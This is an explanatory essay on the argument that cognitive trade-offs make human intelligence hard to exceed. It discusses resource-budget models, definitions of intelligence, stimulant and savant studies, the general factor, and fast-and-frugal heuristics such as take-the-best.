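# Can human-level intelligence be exceeded? The argument from cognitive trade-offs

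## The argument that human intelligence is hard to exceed

The argument from cognitive trade-offs, used in psychology, evolutionary biology and the philosophy of artificial intelligence, is that surpassing the human mind is harder than matching it. In a trade-off, improving one valuable property worsens another. Thicker tubes, for example, make a bicycle frame stiffer but also heavier. If mental abilities trade off in this way, and if evolution has already balanced them well, then raising one ability above the human level will reduce another. Psychologists have used this reasoning to explain why drugs that sharpen attention help some people and hinder others, and a few writers have applied it to machines.

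Many people instead picture intelligence as a single quantity that can always increase. The Intrinsic Perspective's *superintelligence is a free lunch* calls this picture "deistic" because its single scale runs from rocks to a godlike AI. The optimistic essay *Plenty of Room Above Us* attributes the human level to accidents, such as the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that fits through a primate's birth canal, and denies that it is a natural plateau.

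In numbered steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Mental abilities compete for shared resources, so that beyond some point one of them can improve only at the expense of another.
2. Natural selection has brought human beings close to the best compromise among these abilities.
3. The same competition binds any thinker, whatever its material.
4. Therefore a copy of the human compromise is easier to build than something better all round.

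The conclusion is only that exceeding human intelligence is harder than copying it. Copying a human mind might still be extremely difficult, and a better mind might still be possible. The reasoning is that a builder who copies has a working example to study, while a builder who wants to improve on it must find a new design when most changes make things worse.

Any one of the premises could be false, and each failure would leave a different way to exceed human intelligence. Perhaps mental abilities do not compete, because memory, reasoning and planning all draw on one common faculty. Strengthening that faculty would then strengthen all of them. Or perhaps they do compete, but natural selection stopped short of the best compromise. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, a chapter on human enhancement, Bostrom and Sandberg grant that tampering with complex evolved systems often fails or backfires. They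 respond with the "evolutionary optimality challenge", which is to ask of any proposed improvement why, if it would be beneficial, we have not already evolved it. Where there is a good answer, the human compromise may leave room for improvement.

Even if cognitive trade-offs are real and humans balance them well, other thinkers may face different limits. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) links familiar features of human thought, such as learning rapidly and breaking problems into parts, to the particular constraints on human thinking. A system with different constraints must solve different computational problems, so the best compromise for a human need not be the best for that system.

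### A budget of 100

A resource budget is the total energy, time, tissue or hardware that a mind can divide among its abilities. Suppose a mind has a budget of 100 units and two abilities, memory and reasoning, and that the level of each ability equals the square root of the units it receives. The square root represents diminishing returns, meaning that the first units given to an ability improve it more than the last.

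| Design | Units for memory | Units for reasoning | Memory | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split of 100 | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Tilt towards memory | 64 | 36 | 8 | 6 |
| Stronger tilt | 81 | 19 | 9 | 4.36 |
| Wasteful design, 28 units idle | 36 | 36 | 6 | 6 |
| Even split of 200 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

The frontier is the set of designs that cannot improve in one ability without losing some of another, given fixed resources. Here it is a quarter-circle, on which the squares of the two abilities add up to 100. As a design moves along the frontier toward one ability, each point gained requires a larger loss in the other. From the even split, raising memory by 0.93 lowers reasoning by 1.07, and raising memory by one more point lowers reasoning by another 1.64. The wasteful design lies inside the frontier, so it can improve in both abilities at once by using its idle units.

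Doubling the budget pushes the whole frontier outward. An even split now gives more memory and more reasoning than before, though the two still compete in the same way. Raising both abilities by a tenth takes 21 per cent more budget, and doubling both takes four times as much. In this model, surpassing a balanced mind in both abilities always takes a larger budget than matching it, but there is no upper limit.

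That result shows that the premise about other thinkers is ambiguous. On a weak reading, it means that every mind faces some trade-offs. This is very plausible, but it does not support the conclusion, because a mind with 200 units faces trade-offs and still does better on both counts. The argument needs a strong reading, on which any mind we could build has roughly the human frontier, with a similar budget and a similar return on each unit. Much of the later dispute is about whether anything justifies the strong reading.

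Which compromise is best also depends on how much each ability counts. If memory and reasoning count equally, the even split is best, with a total of 14.14. If memory counts three times as much, the best split gives it 90 units, and the weighted total is 31.6, about 12 per cent more than the 28.3 that an even split of the same budget gives. Natural selection favoured abilities according to how much they helped survival and reproduction in past environments. Someone who wants a mind for proving theorems would weight abilities differently, and may find a better point on the same frontier even if selection found the best compromise for survival and reproduction.

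Selection may also have missed the best design by its own standard. Because it works through small improvements, it can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though a distant design may be better. The two-ability model has only one optimum for any fixed weights, so this problem cannot arise there. Whether it arises for brains is a question about biology. The argument can still hold if human intelligence is only a local optimum, provided that better designs are also hard for engineers to find. But it then rests on the difficulty of the search rather than the excellence of the human mind.

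### Three measures of intelligence

So far, "ability" has been a number with no specified meaning. The argument's implications depend on what that number measures, and researchers have proposed very different measures.

Psychologists usually use "intelligence" to mean a score on a test. Alfred Binet's test of 1905, the first in the modern style, consisted of 30 short tasks, such as comparing weights and remembering digits, and it compared each child with others of the same age. Modern IQ tests keep that comparison, and their makers fit the scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, in the United States, a standard deviation of 15. An IQ is therefore always a position within some group, as Legg and Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). A score of 200 would lie 6.7 standard deviations above the mean, which on a bell curve is rarer than one person in 70 billion, so no living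 population is large enough to calibrate it. Scores also lose their usual meaning outside our species. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, note that language models already beat the human average on such tests. In people a high score may go together with broader competence, but that link need not hold in a machine.

Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure that would apply to any system at all. They imagine an agent that acts in an environment, receives observations and rewards in return, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. Its universal intelligence is

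Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward that the agent can expect there. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more: one that takes 10 bits has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits about a millionth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have paid off outranks it.

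AIXI ranks highest on this scale. It is a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward over all these environments, and no computer can run it. Legg and Hutter do not know where humans would rank. They suspect that the human brain, much of which serves the human senses, is "quite specialized" and might not score far above some learning algorithms. On this measure, the premise that humans are near an optimum has no support, because natural selection never rewarded success across all computable environments.

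The weights are not fully neutral, because K depends on the choice of a reference machine, roughly the programming language used to write the descriptions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any computable way of behaving, even doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, and Legg and Hutter had expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. But nobody has found a principled way to identify the natural machines, so a claim that some system outranks humanity on this scale depends on an implicit choice of weights.

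In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a stated range of tasks. The definition corrects for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks depart from that experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practice unfamiliar tasks for the same number of hours, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a designer can produce it with built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of training data. Chollet saw no reason in advance to treat human efficiency as an upper bound, though he has since spoken of an optimum beyond which gains become marginal.

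A machine can be more intelligent than a person under one of these definitions but not another. One that remembers everything and reads a library in an afternoon may learn no more efficiently than a person, and so be no more intelligent in Chollet's sense, yet still outperform people on many tests and in many environments. An argument that human learning is close to the best possible therefore does not show that human performance is too.

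### Four meanings of "exceed"

The word "exceed" also needs to be defined carefully. A system might exceed people by being faster, or by being better at some tasks, at every task, or at most of the tasks that matter.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his three forms of superhuman intellect. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and a quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. Speed is the simplest case. The trade-off argument does not rule out a mind that makes the same compromises as a human mind but runs faster, unless speed itself draws on the fixed budget, for instance by using up energy. Speed even weakens the argument a little. If the budget is the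 number of mental steps available before a deadline, a mind that runs twice as fast has 200 steps where a person has 100, and it can use the extra steps to do better. Adding members to a collective has a similar effect on problems that divide into parts.

The trade-off argument predicts that some minds will surpass ours on some tasks. A design with 9 in memory and 4.36 in reasoning beats the balanced mind at memory and loses at reasoning. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote Bostrom's examples of bats, which interpret sonar better than we do, and of calculators and chess programs. They expect AI systems to remain superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others, sometimes within a single field. Such uneven performance is compatible with the trade-off argument but does not prove it, since a system can also be uneven because its makers have not yet worked on its weak points.

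No system can beat humans on every task, and Leike and Hutter's theorem on the frontier shows why. If a rival does better than a person in some environment, the two must at some point have acted differently after the same history. We can construct a task that repeats this history and then gives full reward forever to whoever acts as the person did and nothing to anyone else, so the person wins. Legg and Hutter give a more concrete example. A man lays out twenty $10 notes and hands one over each time the player says yes, but he will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A clever player learns that saying yes earns money and is shot, while a less clever one may survive by luck.

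The theorem places every possible way of behaving, including permanent inaction, on the frontier when the tasks are all computable environments, because tasks can be designed for each one to win. In this sense, humans do not surpass even a stone. To be informative, an argument from trade-offs therefore needs a narrower set of tasks, chosen without favouring human strengths.

People usually discuss superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, of an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition gives the argument a specific claim to deny, and "greatly" matters as much as "virtually all". Suppose ten abilities share a budget of 500, so that an even split gives each of them 7.07. Abandoning one ability raises the other nine to 7.45, which beats the balanced mind on nine abilities with no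 extra resources, but only by 5 per cent. Abandoning five raises the remaining five to 10, a lead of 41 per cent on half the list. With a fixed budget and a fixed return on each unit, a mind can lead slightly on most abilities or by a large margin on fewer. To lead by a large margin on most of them, it needs a larger budget or a better return, so the argument depends on the claim that these are hard to get.

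## How one ability can cost another, and why abilities still rise together

Much of the support for the premise that mental abilities compete comes from attempts to improve the mind with drugs. In 2011 the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig raised a version of the evolutionary optimality challenge against these attempts. Small molecular changes can improve memory in laboratory animals. One such change is an oversupply of one receptor in the hippocampus, a brain region that helps to form memories. As far as they knew, no natural population carries this change. Their explanation is that improvements have drawbacks, which can affect the task they were meant to help or other abilities.

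### Staying on one goal for too long

Many tasks require a person to decide when to switch from one activity to another. Someone naming as many animals as possible may begin with pets and move on to farm animals when they struggle to think of more pets. They will miss easy answers if they move on too early and waste time if they move on too late.

Let F(t) be the payoff from staying on a goal for t seconds, and let T be the time it takes to switch to the next one. The payoff per second is then F(t)/(t + T). Hills and Hertwig illustrate this with F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t), which rises quickly and then flattens, and a switching time of 5 seconds. The payoff per second is highest when its derivative is zero, which happens when

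F′(t) = F(t)/(t + T)

The best time to leave the current goal is when it yields no more per second than the average over the whole cycle. With the paper's values, this condition becomes e^(0.6t) = 0.6t + 4, which gives t ≈ 2.9 seconds.

| Seconds on the goal | Payoff collected | Payoff per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.075 |
| 2.9 | 0.82 | 0.104 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.067 |

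Suppose a drug makes everyone stay on each goal for two seconds longer. A distractible person who used to leave after 1 second now leaves after 3 and gains 39 per cent, while a person who already stayed for 3 seconds now stays for 5 and loses 9 per cent. The best time to stay on a goal also varies with the task. It falls to 1.5 seconds if switching takes 1 second and rises to 4.6 if switching takes 20, so no single level of persistence is best for every task.

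This curve shows the best setting of one control, not a ceiling on performance. If a mind collected its payoff twice as fast (1.2 instead of 0.6), its best time would drop to 1.9 seconds and its payoff per second would rise by 25 per cent. People can therefore have too much focus even if a better mind, at its own best level of focus, would outperform them on the whole task.

### Costs to other abilities

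High doses of caffeine often bring anxiety and a loss of fine motor control. People with a large working memory, which holds information ready for use during a task, often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they are ignoring. Hills and Hertwig count both as trade-offs between domains. They also claim that, beyond the best compromise between two abilities, a gain in one causes a larger loss in the other.

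The reason is diminishing returns, as in the budget of 100 units. At the best compromise, one more unit would be worth the same in either ability. Moving units from one ability to the other gains more than it loses until that point, and loses more than it gains afterward, because each further unit adds less to the ability that receives it and takes more from the other.

So the claim about size depends on where the mind starts. Hills and Hertwig derive it for traits that selection has already brought to a stable optimum, and that starting point is a separate premise of the argument. They also say the human mind need not be optimally designed, although they think evolutionary theory makes a "supermind", improved across all domains, extremely unlikely. A person short of sleep is well away from the optimum, and a stimulant might help that person a lot with little downside. That would not be evidence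 against competition between abilities.

Colzato, Hommel and Beste (2020), in *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement*, defend a stronger view, which they call the "net zero-sum" framework. They argue that the brain has limited capacity, so an improvement in one function must bring some loss in another. They support this with game theory, in which, they write, one party's gain is another's loss. But that is true only of zero-sum games, and limited capacity does not make the brain's functions zero-sum, since some of that capacity may be idle. Colzato and colleagues add that researchers may miss a loss because they did not measure the function that suffered. That may often be true, but then an experiment that finds no loss can never count against the theory. To test the theory fairly, researchers have to name in advance the ability they expect to get worse.

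### Evidence from drugs, savants and brain stimulation

Hills and Hertwig rely chiefly on two studies of stimulants as evidence of trade-offs within a task. *Cognitive effects of modafinil in student volunteers may depend on IQ* (Randall, Shneerson and File, 2005) pooled two earlier experiments on modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, for a total of 89 healthy students. Across the whole sample, a 200 mg dose reduced the number of missed targets in a test of sustained attention. Several effects varied with IQ, and according to Hills and Hertwig, only the students with lower IQs performed better on the drug.

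This is weak evidence of a trade-off. A student who already catches nearly every target has little room to improve, and a failure to improve is not a loss. The analysis was also retrospective, and researchers who test several interactions after the fact are likely to find some by chance. Other groups have since failed to replicate early reports that modafinil helps healthy, well-rested people. The review *Pills or Push-Ups?* nevertheless agrees that the drug seems to help low performers more than high performers, and adds that it may impair creative and flexible thinking.

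*When we enhance cognition with Adderall, do we sacrifice creativity?* (Farah, Haimm and colleagues, 2009) reported that Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts prescribed for attention disorders, improved low performers' results on one test but made high performers' results worse. The test asked for a word that links three others, as "cheese" links "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". According to the blog post *cognitive enhancement side effect* (2009), sixteen students took a single 10 mg dose in a double-blind trial, in which neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who had taken the drug.

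With sixteen people, chance is a plausible alternative explanation. Scores vary from day to day, and people who do unusually well on one day tend to do less well on the next. If scores on two days correlate at 0.5, a group that scores 10 points above the mean on the placebo day should average only 5 points above it on the drug day, even if the drug does nothing. Low scorers should rise towards the mean in the same way. Any study that sorts people by their placebo scores will therefore make the drug appear to help low scorers and hurt high scorers.

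*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) reports a more demanding trial. Forty people aged 18 to 35 attended four sessions at least a week apart. They took a placebo at one session and a different stimulant at each of the others: methylphenidate (Ritalin), dextroamphetamine or modafinil. At each session they worked on eight knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry when the items differ in weight and value. Such problems resemble many everyday choices and reward systematic search.

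The drugs made people work harder. On methylphenidate they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem and made six more moves (putting an item into the bag or taking one out). On dextroamphetamine they spent 19 seconds longer and made seven more moves. The increases on modafinil were smaller and not statistically significant. The drugs did not significantly change the chance of finding the best solution, which was about 50 per cent overall, and they slightly lowered the value of what people packed. The average gain in value per move fell on all three drugs. People's first full bags also had less in common with the best solution, which suggests that their search had become more random. These results broadly match the model of goal-switching, which predicts that people who persist more will choose less carefully.

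Bowman and colleagues also found that people whose moves were better than average on placebo tended to make worse moves than average on the drugs, and vice versa. For methylphenidate the correlation was −0.43. Day-to-day variation cannot easily explain this, because it would move scores towards the mean but not past it. Other results fit badly with a simple curve on which everyone has a best level of stimulation. Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine both raise dopamine activity and should move people along the curve in the same direction, yet those who did relatively well on one tended to do relatively badly on the other. Scores on separate tests of memory, planning and reaction time also did not predict who would gain or lose. The trial is good evidence that stimulants can increase effort while lowering its quality, but little evidence for the broader idea that clever people are already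 at their peak and so have the most to lose.

Hills and Hertwig's clearest natural evidence that strength in one ability can weaken others is the savant, a person with a spectacular skill in one domain, such as calendar calculation, and poor performance in others. But the definition of a savant already includes this contrast. Someone who calculates dates instantly and is also good at everything else counts as gifted, so the sample excludes them. To show that the skill causes the weakness, or that the skill and the weaker abilities draw on a shared resource, researchers would have to find everyone with the skill and compare them with similar people who lack it. Another of their examples, a claim that selection for intelligence raised the rate of certain inherited diseases among Ashkenazi Jews, is contested, and the case for trade-offs does not depend on it.

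Brain stimulation avoids the selection problem because the experimenter decides who receives it. Hills and Hertwig cite work by the neuroscientist Allan Snyder, who reported that magnetic pulses that briefly suppress part of the brain can bring out savant-like skills in healthy people. If that is right, ordinary brains have abilities that other processes normally block. But an experiment that measures only those skills cannot show a trade-off, because it misses whatever the person does worse while the pulses last.

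Colzato and colleagues describe an experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh that measured both a gain and a loss. Participants learned numerical material while a weak electric current passed through the skull. Stimulating one brain area helped them learn the material but left them less able to use it automatically. Stimulating another area had the opposite effect. If the current had simply made people more alert or more tired, both measures should have moved in the same direction. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of competition between abilities than the existence of savants, although it tested only two aspects of learning and provides little evidence about abilities as broad as memory and reasoning.

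### A map of four properties

In *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition*, Del Giudice and Crespi (2018) organize many cognitive trade-offs around four properties that any system with a function can have. Performance is the ability to produce the intended result. Efficiency is the ability to do so with few resources, including time, energy and physical machinery. Robustness is the ability to keep performing despite noise or damage, and flexibility is the ability to perform over a wide range of inputs, including new ones.

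Each property can conflict with every other, which gives six pairs.

| Pair | Example in cognition |
|---|---|
| Performance and efficiency | Faster decisions contain more errors |
| Performance and robustness | People who guard against the worst case earn less in normal conditions |
| Performance and flexibility | London taxi drivers know the city well but learn new spatial information less well than bus drivers |
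| Efficiency and robustness | Holding a goal in mind protects it from distraction but uses up attention |
| Efficiency and flexibility | An automatic skill, such as driving, takes little attention but is hard to change when traffic switches sides |
| Robustness and flexibility | A memory that resists interference is harder to update |

The trade-off between speed and accuracy has the strongest support. Researchers have found it in many species and in tasks as different as visual discrimination and foraging. A common explanation is that people and animals make decisions by gradually collecting noisy evidence. Each additional sample improves the estimate but takes time, so a person who requires less evidence answers sooner and makes more mistakes. The trade-off is easy to observe because the same person can switch between favoring speed and favoring accuracy from one minute to the next.

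The taxi drivers are a less certain case. Compared with bus drivers, who follow fixed routes, they had a larger mid-posterior hippocampus and a smaller anterior part, and their weakness in learning new spatial information was associated with the smaller anterior part. The comparison is clever because both groups drive through the same city all day. But everyone studied was already a driver, so the comparison alone cannot establish that learning the streets caused the loss.

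Del Giudice and Crespi's framework also includes ways around a trade-off. Statisticians can average the predictions of many models, each of which is accurate on the whole but easily swayed by noise. The errors partly cancel, so the combined prediction is both accurate and robust, but it takes more computing and is therefore less efficient. Designers can even make some badly arranged systems more robust without any loss elsewhere, by rearranging the same parts. The framework therefore supports only the weak reading of the premise about other thinkers, that every mind faces some trade-offs. It does not estimate how much of one trait a mind must lose to gain another, or what resources a mind could use.

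### Why test scores rise together

People with good memories also tend to reason well, although one might expect the opposite if mental abilities compete. Scores on different mental tests almost always correlate positively, typically at about 0.3 to 0.6, even when the tests are as different as vocabulary and rotating shapes. Psychologists summarise this pattern with the general factor, or g, a statistical measure of what the scores have in common. If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.4, the best single summary of them accounts for 46 per cent of the variation in scores.

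If abilities competed strictly, the correlations between them would be negative on average. Suppose that everyone has the same fixed total to divide among ten abilities, and that the divisions vary from person to person without favouring any ability. The correlation between any two abilities must then average −1/9, or about −0.11. This is only slightly negative, because a gain in one ability takes a little from each of the other nine, but it is far from 0.4.

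The objection extends beyond mental tests. The biologist PZ Myers argued that a human designed only for intelligence would resemble a car designed only for speed, without regard for safety or comfort. The blog post *Myers’ Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor* replies that, among existing people, the more intelligent tend to be healthier, taller and longer-lived. It reports that someone with an IQ of 115 is 20 per cent more likely to live to 76 than someone with an IQ of 100. The post, which is self-described speculation, discusses several possible causes, including differences in the number of harmful mutations people carry. Whatever the cause, these correlations are positive, not negative as Myers's analogy suggests.

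Biologists found the same puzzle in animals. An animal that uses energy for growth cannot use it for offspring, yet often the individuals that grow the most also have the most offspring. In 1986 van Noordwijk and de Jong explained how this can happen, and households offer a parallel. Money spent on a house cannot be spent on a car, but rich households tend to have both a better house and a better car, because incomes differ more than tastes do.

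The model needs only two quantities for each individual, a total budget B and the share p of it that goes to the first of two abilities. If each ability is simply the number of units it receives, the levels are pB and (1 − p)B. Let budgets have mean μ and standard deviation σ_B, and let shares average one half with standard deviation σ_p. If budget and share are independent, the covariance between the two abilities is

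σ_B²/4 − σ_p²(μ² + σ_B²)

The first term comes from differences in the total budget, which raise or lower the abilities together, and the second comes from differences in how the budget is divided, which raise some abilities while lowering others. When these differences are modest, the sign of the correlation depends on whether the total or the division varies more relative to its mean.

| Variation in budget | Variation in share | Correlation between the abilities |
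|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | +0.59 |
| 10% | 10% | about 0 |
| 10% | 20% | −0.60 |

Here "variation" means the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. In every row, each person faces the same strict trade-off, in which a unit given to one ability is taken from the other. A positive correlation across people therefore cannot rule out a trade-off between abilities within each person.

Del Giudice and Crespi apply this reasoning to the brain. People with higher IQs tend to use less glucose in the brain while they solve problems, especially easy ones, even though accurate signalling between neurons takes energy. A likely reason is the condition of their white matter, the insulated fibres that connect brain regions. Fibres in good condition carry signals with less noise while using less energy, although accuracy still takes energy in every brain. Similarly, people who process information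 at a high rate can be both faster and more accurate than others, but each of them will still make more mistakes when hurried.

This reply preserves the premise that abilities compete, but it weakens the larger argument. It works only if people differ more in their total budgets than in how they divide them. In that case, some people already surpass others in every ability because they have larger budgets or get more from each unit. The trade-offs are real but explain little of why one person is more capable than another. Whether a mind could surpass the whole human range then depends mostly on how far the budget can grow.

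### How to tell the explanations apart

We would also expect positive correlations if all these abilities drew on one common faculty, so we cannot use the correlations to distinguish this explanation from a shared budget. A third possibility is that each test draws on a different but overlapping sample of many small processes, which would also make the tests correlate.

Negative correlations that remain after removing the general factor from people's test scores don't necessarily show that abilities compete. The simplest way to remove it, subtracting each person's average from their scores on ten tests, forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.11 whether or not any abilities compete. Researchers need a measure of the budget that does not come from the same scores, such as the condition of the white matter or the energy available to the brain. Among people who are equal on that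 measure, those with better memories should reason somewhat worse if abilities compete, but better if the abilities share a common faculty.

People with low general intelligence scores tend to do poorly on everything, while people with high scores more often have marked strengths and weaknesses. Some psychologists see this as a hint of specialisation. The pattern would appear if budgets varied less near the top, making differences in how people divide them easier to see. But it would also appear if some illnesses and injuries lowered every score. Selecting people for high total scores also narrows the range of budgets, which by itself weakens the correlations between abilities.

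Experiments within a person are more informative, because they can change how the budget is divided while its size stays roughly constant. If researchers train or stimulate one ability and a second ability they named beforehand gets worse, the two probably compete. If the second improves, the two may share a faculty, or the treatment may have enlarged the whole budget, as a good night's sleep does. To tell which, researchers have to hold sleep, energy and practice time equal and check whether the benefit also reaches abilities that have little in common with the trained one.

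Speed and accuracy easily pass this kind of test, since telling people to hurry makes them faster and less accurate within minutes. The stimulant trial suggests a similar trade-off between persistence and care. These are ways of using a mind, and a person can often adjust them to suit the task. There is much weaker evidence of direct competition between broad abilities such as memory and reasoning, which are what people usually mean when they ask whether something could be more intelligent than a human being.

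## Heuristics and logic

A heuristic is a simple rule for reaching a judgement while ignoring part of the available information. Some heuristics predict better than elaborate calculations, even when the calculations take no effort. Psychologists long treated heuristics as a compromise that saves effort but gives worse answers. On that view, a mind with more computing power could surpass human judgement just by taking fewer shortcuts. If heuristics commonly predict better, however, extra computing power is less useful than it seems, and human reliance on shortcuts may be close to the best compromise.

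### The cost of exact reasoning

Suppose someone believes that Anna is at home, that her car is outside whenever she is at home, and that her car is not outside. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but all three cannot. A truth table shows this by listing every combination of truth values for the basic propositions, "Anna is at home" and "her car is outside". No row makes all three beliefs true. Two propositions need four rows, and each further proposition doubles the number of rows, so n propositions need 2^n rows.

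The philosopher Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, imagined a computer that checks one row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. If it had started at the big bang, which he put at 20 billion years ago, it would have checked fewer than 2 × 10^41 of the roughly 3.5 × 10^41 rows in the table for 138 propositions. Even a computer a million times as fast could handle only about 20 more propositions. By his rough count, an adult's memory, perception and motor skills contain some three million items.

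Truth tables are a crude method, though. Programs called SAT solvers rule out many rows at once and often settle practical problems with many thousands of propositions. But nobody knows a method that is quick on every problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Logic that includes "all" and "some" is harder still. Cherniak points out that, by a theorem from the 1930s, no procedure can decide in every case whether a conclusion in this logic follows from its premises.

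These limits apply to any thinker, so every mind has to leave some of its beliefs unchecked. They do not imply that the human way of doing this is close to the best possible. A machine that could check ten thousand beliefs would still not be perfectly consistent, but it would come much closer than a person does.

### Why ignoring data can help

Exact reasoning can also give worse predictions. Suppose you want to predict how late your train will be tomorrow. Delays on your line have an average of 10 minutes, which you do not know, and a standard deviation of 6 minutes. You could always predict 8 minutes, the average for the whole railway, or you could predict the average of the delays you have recorded.

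Statisticians divide the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the distance between the truth and a method's average prediction across all the samples of data you might have collected. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one sample to another. Noise is the variation in what is being predicted that neither method can predict.

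The fixed prediction has a bias of 2 minutes and no variance, so its error is 4 + 0 + 36 = 40. The average of n recorded days has no bias, but its variance is 36/n.

| Days recorded | Error of the fixed prediction | Error of the recorded average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 45 |
| 9 | 40 | 40 |
| 36 | 40 | 37 |

With fewer than nine days of records, ignoring them gives better predictions, even if keeping them takes no effort and the arithmetic takes no time. This is true only because 8 is a good guess. If the railway's average were 20 minutes, the fixed prediction would have an error of 136, and a prediction from a single day of records would be more accurate.

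Flexible methods face the same difficulty. In *Homo Heuristicus*, the psychologists Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) fitted curves to London's daily temperatures in 2000, using samples of 30 days. Curves with more adjustable numbers fitted the sample better, but a fairly simple curve with five was best at predicting the other days' temperatures. The more complicated curves also followed accidental ups and downs in the sample, which statisticians call overfitting.

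### Take-the-best

*Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* introduced the best-known rule of this kind. In it, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) consider how a person might decide whether Hamburg or Cologne has more inhabitants without knowing either population. The person can use cues, which are facts that tend to go with size, such as having a football team in the top German league. The validity of a cue is

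v = R/(R + W)

where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers it gives on pairs of cities that it can tell apart. If the city with a team is the larger one in 80 such pairs and the smaller one in 20, the cue has a validity of 0.8.

The rule, called take-the-best, has four steps.

1. If you recognise only one city, choose it. If you recognise neither, guess.
2. If you recognise both, recall the most valid cue for each.
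3. If one city has the feature and the other does not, choose the city that has it and stop.
4. Otherwise go on to the next cue, and guess if none is left.

Suppose a person ranks three cues in the order national capital, top-league team and state capital. Neither Hamburg nor Cologne is the national capital, and in 1996 both had a top-league team. Hamburg is a state capital and Cologne is not, so the person correctly chooses Hamburg. They ignore anything else they know about the two cities.

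The first step uses ignorance. Hertwig and Todd (2003), in *More Is Not Always Better*, asked Americans and Germans which of 50 leading American colleges they had heard of. The Americans recognised 75 per cent and the Germans 22 per cent. Yet choosing the recognised college from each pair would have given the Germans 58 per cent correct answers and the Americans 54 per cent. These scores match what people would get by guessing whenever they recognised both colleges or neither, so they leave out anything else the Americans knew. In a fairer test, students in Chicago could use all their knowledge to compare the sizes of cities. They scored 71 per cent on American cities and 73 per cent on German ones. The result is striking, but the difference is small and the German pairs may have been easier.

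When each cue outweighs all the later ones combined, as with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the later cues can never reverse the decision. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008) report in *One-Reason Decision Making* that take-the-best, which relies on one reason, then performs exactly as well as a weighted sum of all the cues. They found this pattern of weights in 4 of 20 real data sets. The pattern explains how take-the-best can match the weighted sum, but not how it can outperform it.

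### Tests against rival methods

Those 20 data sets covered subjects such as house prices, school dropout rates and the fertility of fish. In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein used them to compare take-the-best with three other methods. Tallying counts the cues on each side and ignores their validity. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, estimates a weight for every cue and allows for overlap between cues. The third works like take-the-best but tries the cues in random order. Each method learned from part of the data and then made predictions about the rest. Hertwig and Todd report the average results.

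| Method | Cues used | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 73% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Random cue order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was best at describing the cases it had already seen but lost nine points on new ones. Take-the-best lost only two.

Gigerenzer and Brighton also discuss an earlier study by Chater and colleagues, which compared take-the-best with stronger rivals: a neural network, two methods that judge a new case by its resemblance to stored ones, and a program that builds decision trees. On German city sizes, take-the-best matched or beat all of them when the methods learned from up to 40 per cent of the cities, and lost when they learned from more. But Chater and colleagues tested the methods on every city, including those used for learning, which favours methods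 that overfit. When Brighton repeated the comparison, testing only on new cities, take-the-best won at every sample size.

A further comparison traces the reason to how take-the-best ranks cues, which is by each cue's validity alone. A more careful version ranks each cue by its validity on the pairs that earlier cues have failed to settle. This uses more information and fits the known cities better, but on new cities its accuracy fell to about the level of the rival programs. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that, of all possible orders of nine cues, the one that worked best on the known cities also predicted new cities less well than the simple ranking.

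The simple ranking does not always predict better. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment in which the cues were unrelated to one another, and the careful ranking predicted better there. The simple ranking predicted better in another environment, where every cue was as closely related to the answer as possible. Neither ranking had much bias in either environment, so nearly all of the difference in accuracy came from variance.

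Simple rules can also do well in investing. One study used seven investment problems to compare 14 sophisticated methods of dividing money among funds with a rule that divided it equally. The sophisticated methods used ten years of past returns, and the equal split used none. The equal split came first on one measure of performance and fifth on another, and none of the 14 methods consistently earned more. Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel prize for working out the optimal division, used the equal split for his own retirement savings.

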